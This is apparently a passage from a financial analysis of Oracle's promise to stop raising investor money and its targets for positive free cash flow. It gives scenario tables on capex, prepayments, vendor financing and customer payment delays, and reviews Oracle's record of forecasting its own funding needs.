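Analysts had expected negative free cash flow in fiscal 2029, according to *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow* (Dina, 2026). *Oracle expects to turn cash flow positive* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Maxson said Oracle would begin paying for its own growth that year.

Oracle's wording is more careful than some headlines. In its November statement, it said it continued to "expect" positive free cash flow in late fiscal 2028 but was "targeting" more than $30 billion the year after. It described both as forward-looking and accepted no duty to update them. The fundraising limit is the only firm promise of the four, and Oracle reached it on 2 November. Under its own rule, it can't raise new money from investors for the next three and a half years.

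But the limit doesn't restrict how much rent Oracle can promise or how much developers can borrow to build its sites. TechRepublic's *Oracle’s AI Data Center Funding Tests OCI Delivery Timelines* counts such loans among the ways Oracle finances its expansion. Oracle also said it would need less cash up front because of customer prepayments, hardware that customers supply themselves, and vendor financing. In vendor financing, a supplier delivers equipment now and accepts payment later, in effect lending Oracle the price.

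Vendor financing can also make free cash flow look better, as a finance lease does. If accountants treat it as a loan from the supplier, the purchase never appears in capex and the repayments don't reduce free cash flow. Oracle said in November that its vendor financing was in place but gave no amount. Without that figure, investors can't tell how much of a future $30 billion comes from postponing bills.

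The debt target is also hard to interpret. Adding depreciation to Oracle's adjusted operating profit gives EBITDA of about $36.5 billion for fiscal 2026. Its borrowings in August, minus cash, were about 2.4 times that, already well below the target of 3.5. Ehsan puts Oracle's total debt at $169 billion rather than $125 billion, which makes the ratio about 3.6. The larger total probably includes leases that have begun, and the target makes more sense if Oracle counts them too. In that case, each new data center that opens will add to the debt that Oracle's earnings need to outgrow.

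### Whether the cash lasts through fiscal 2028

Under Oracle's forecasts, the period between the November sale and the return to positive free cash flow will be difficult. The cash shortfall can be estimated from Oracle's earnings plan, since adjusted earnings plus depreciation roughly equal operating cash flow. For fiscal 2026, this method gives $27.5 billion, almost exactly what Oracle's operations brought in without prepayments.

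The table illustrates how much cash Oracle might have left for fiscal 2028, in billions of dollars. One column uses S&P's forecast of a cash deficit of nearly $42 billion in fiscal 2027. The other uses Oracle's forecast earnings of $8.10 a share, which imply a deficit of about $32 billion. Both assume Oracle refinances all its maturing debt.

| | S&P's forecast | Oracle's earnings forecast |
|---|---|---|
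| Cash at the end of August 2026 | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| November sale, before costs | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Free cash flow, September 2026 to May 2027 | −36.6 | −26.7 |
| Dividends over the same months | −4.9 | −4.9 |
| Cash at the end of May 2027 | 14.9 | 24.8 |
| Dividends in fiscal 2028 | −6.5 | −6.5 |
| Left to cover the fiscal 2028 deficit | 8.4 | 18.3 |

In its October 2025 plan, Oracle forecast earnings of $10.65 a share for fiscal 2028. Assuming about 3.2 billion shares and equipment depreciated over six years, that implies operating cash flow of about $62 billion. If capex stays at $92.5 billion, the middle of the fiscal 2027 range, the deficit would be about $30 billion. Oracle would be $12 to $22 billion short and would also have spent all its cash.

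Oracle could close that gap if customers paid in advance or suppliers waited longer for payment. It expects $20 to $25 billion of prepayments in fiscal 2027, and a similar amount in fiscal 2028 would close all or nearly all of the gap, but customers would have to sign new contracts that include prepayment. Positive free cash flow in the second half of fiscal 2028 would be even harder to achieve. If Oracle spreads its capex evenly over the year, it will spend about $46 billion in those six months, three-quarters of the operating cash flow estimated for the whole year. It would need large prepayments, a lot of vendor financing or an early drop in spending.

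When S&P kept Oracle at investment grade in July, it expected the company to sell more shares if the rating came under pressure. Oracle has now promised not to as part of its limit on fundraising, but it still calls its investment-grade rating a priority. If cash runs short in fiscal 2028, Oracle may have to choose between the promise and the rating. Breaking the promise would be sensible, because a downgrade to junk would raise Oracle's costs for years, whereas the main harm from a share sale would be a one-time expense and some lost credibility.

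### What $30 billion of free cash flow requires

To have $30 billion left over in fiscal 2029, Oracle needs $95 billion from operations if it spends $65 billion on capex, or $110 billion if it spends $80 billion.

The lower pair fits Oracle's own plan. Its forecast of $16.00 a share in fiscal 2029 implies adjusted earnings of about $51 billion. Depreciation on equipment bought from fiscal 2025 to 2028 adds about $44 billion, for a total of $95 billion, or 51% of planned revenue of $185 billion.

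Capex of $65 billion is also plausible on Oracle's forecasts, which have cloud infrastructure revenue growing by $52 billion in fiscal 2029 and $37 billion in fiscal 2030. Oracle buys equipment shortly before the equipment starts to bring in revenue, so slower growth should mean smaller purchases. If capex falls in proportion to that growth, it will drop from $92.5 billion to about $66 billion.

The table starts from those figures and changes one or two at a time. All amounts, in billions of dollars, are illustrative and are not adjusted for the lower tax Oracle would pay on lower profits.

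| Case for fiscal 2029 | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle meets its plan | 95.0 | 65.0 | 30.0 |
| Customers make no new prepayments | 90.5 | 65.0 | 25.5 |
| Revenue is 10% short, and costs fall by a quarter of the lost revenue | 81.1 | 65.0 | 16.1 |
| Revenue is 10% short, and costs don't fall | 76.5 | 65.0 | 11.5 |
| Capex stays at its peak | 95.0 | 92.5 | 2.5 |
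| Revenue is 10% short, costs don't fall and capex stays at its peak | 76.5 | 92.5 | −16.0 |
| A customer that owes $60 billion a year pays six months late | 65.0 | 65.0 | 0.0 |
| The same customer pays a year late | 35.0 | 65.0 | −30.0 |

The case without new prepayments assumes that Oracle has already collected $25 to $30 billion in advances and delivers the services customers paid for over six years, so $4 to $5 billion of its revenue each year brings in no new cash.

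A 10% revenue shortfall would leave free cash flow positive but cut it by about half or more, because Oracle can't easily reduce its rent or return its chips. The drop would be smaller if late buildings had delayed the revenue, because Oracle could then postpone some equipment purchases, and capex would fall too.

A payment delay by a large customer would do the most damage. Scott (2026), in *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts*, puts the OpenAI contract at $300 billion over five years, an average of $60 billion a year. Each month of delay would hold back $5 billion, so six months would eliminate the whole $30 billion. Oracle might receive the money the following year, and could still report the revenue if it expected to be paid. But it would have to pay its landlords, suppliers and lenders on time, without raising new money from investors. The case is severe because it assumes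 OpenAI pays nothing during the delay and has prepaid nothing for that year.

Oracle would miss its target if capex stayed at its peak, but whether shareholders would mind depends on the reason. If memory and chip prices rose and Oracle couldn't pass on the cost, the extra spending would add no capacity. Shareholders might welcome the spending if Oracle kept signing profitable contracts and building for them, but the company would still depend on outside money or on customers willing to pay early.

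### Oracle's record of forecasting its own needs

Oracle has been much better at forecasting its revenue than at forecasting how much money it will need.

| Forecast | When Oracle gave it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue above $66 billion in fiscal 2026 | 2024 | $67.4 billion |
| Capex of about $50 billion in fiscal 2026 | December 2025 | $55.7 billion |
| $45 to $50 billion raised in calendar 2026 | February 2026 | About $70 billion |
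| No more bonds in calendar 2026 | February, March and June 2026 | $10 billion sold in November |
| About $40 billion raised in fiscal 2027 | June 2026 | $39.9 billion by November |

The revenue forecast comes from slides in which Oracle (2025) repeated the targets it had set the year before. They also show an earlier target of more than $104 billion for fiscal 2029, which Oracle then raised to $185 billion. Oracle has met its main near-term revenue target, but it hasn't yet shown that it can meet the much larger later ones.

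Oracle's capex in fiscal 2026 was 11% above its forecast, even though the year was more than half over when it gave that forecast. It had also raised the forecast by $15 billion on its December 2025 earnings call. Both forecasts were probably too low because Oracle keeps signing more contracts than it planned for, so it needs more equipment. That is a better reason for overspending than poor cost control, but it makes it harder for Oracle to keep to a fixed limit on fundraising.

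Oracle's statements about bonds were the least reliable, although it presented them as expectations or intentions, not promises. The November sale was consistent with the amount Oracle had said it would raise in the fiscal year, but it came months sooner than Oracle had indicated. Even so, investors who planned around those statements in February had to absorb another $10 billion of debt before the year ended.

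Oracle's capex forecast also changed within a few months. In its June annual report, which capefearadvisors quotes, Oracle expected capex to keep rising in fiscal 2027 "and in the following fiscal years". By October, it expected capex to fall in fiscal 2029. The two statements are compatible only if "the following fiscal years" meant little more than fiscal 2028. The $30 billion target is less credible because it depends on a fall that Oracle began forecasting so recently.

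Oracle's executives have also sounded too confident about how far customers' money can fund its expansion. In March, Fortune (2026) quoted Clay Magouyrk, one of the chief executives, as saying that customers' hardware and upfront payments let Oracle "continue expanding without any negative cash flow". That may be true of the contracts he was discussing, but the company's overall free cash flow was negative in the quarter to August, even with $11.4 billion of prepayments.

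Given this record, Oracle's limit on fundraising is more doubtful than its revenue plan. Oracle would have stayed within its February range if it had stopped raising money in August, but it went $20 billion over because it then needed money for the next fiscal year. It could exceed the new limit in the same way if it takes on work outside its plan.

### Whether Oracle can stop raising money and keep up

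Oracle's rivals haven't promised to stop raising money. Microsoft, whose cash still exceeded its capex, offered $25 billion of notes at the same time as Oracle's November sale, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle's $10B Stock, $10B Notes and Microsoft's $25B Notes Total $45B* (2026). Alphabet can still sell up to $27.6 billion of shares through its program, and Meta has plans for up to $60 billion more.

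Oracle won't keep up with the other hyperscalers' spending in dollars. Alphabet's capex is forecast at about $300 billion in 2027, more than three times Oracle's at its peak. Oracle's plan requires it to cut spending in fiscal 2029, whatever the others do, and it expects to fund itself partly because its growth will slow.

Oracle may not need to spend as much as hyperscalers such as Alphabet, because it rents computing power to companies that have already signed contracts, and its spending only has to keep up with those contracts. It plans to add seven gigawatts of data center capacity over the next couple of years and to have more than ten by the end of fiscal 2028. At William Blair's estimate of $25 billion a gigawatt, the new capacity would cost about $175 billion, slightly less than two years of capex at the peak rate. Oracle's budget is therefore about enough for the expansion it has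 announced, with little left for anything else.

The limit would restrict Oracle's new business. Oracle structured its newest AI contracts so that they didn't add to the capital it planned to raise, and it can keep growing this way as long as customers pay for their own chips. Meta can afford to, but a young AI company with little cash would rather have its cloud provider buy the chips and bill it monthly. A provider with Microsoft's AAA rating can borrow to buy them far more cheaply than Oracle can. Oracle could lose some of these cash-poor customers, though they are also the ones most likely to default.

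The restriction would ease if Oracle met its later targets. Its long-term target of $21 in earnings per share in fiscal 2030 implies operating cash flow of about $120 billion, by the same rough method. Oracle could then spend as much on capex as it does at the peak and still have money left over. But it will eventually have to replace the roughly $240 billion of equipment it will have bought from fiscal 2026 to 2028. Replacing everything after six years at the same cost would take about $80 billion a year from fiscal 2032 to 2034, more than the $65 billion of capex assumed for fiscal 2029. If operating cash flow were still $120 billion by then, Oracle would have about $40 billion a year left for dividends, debt repayments and growth.
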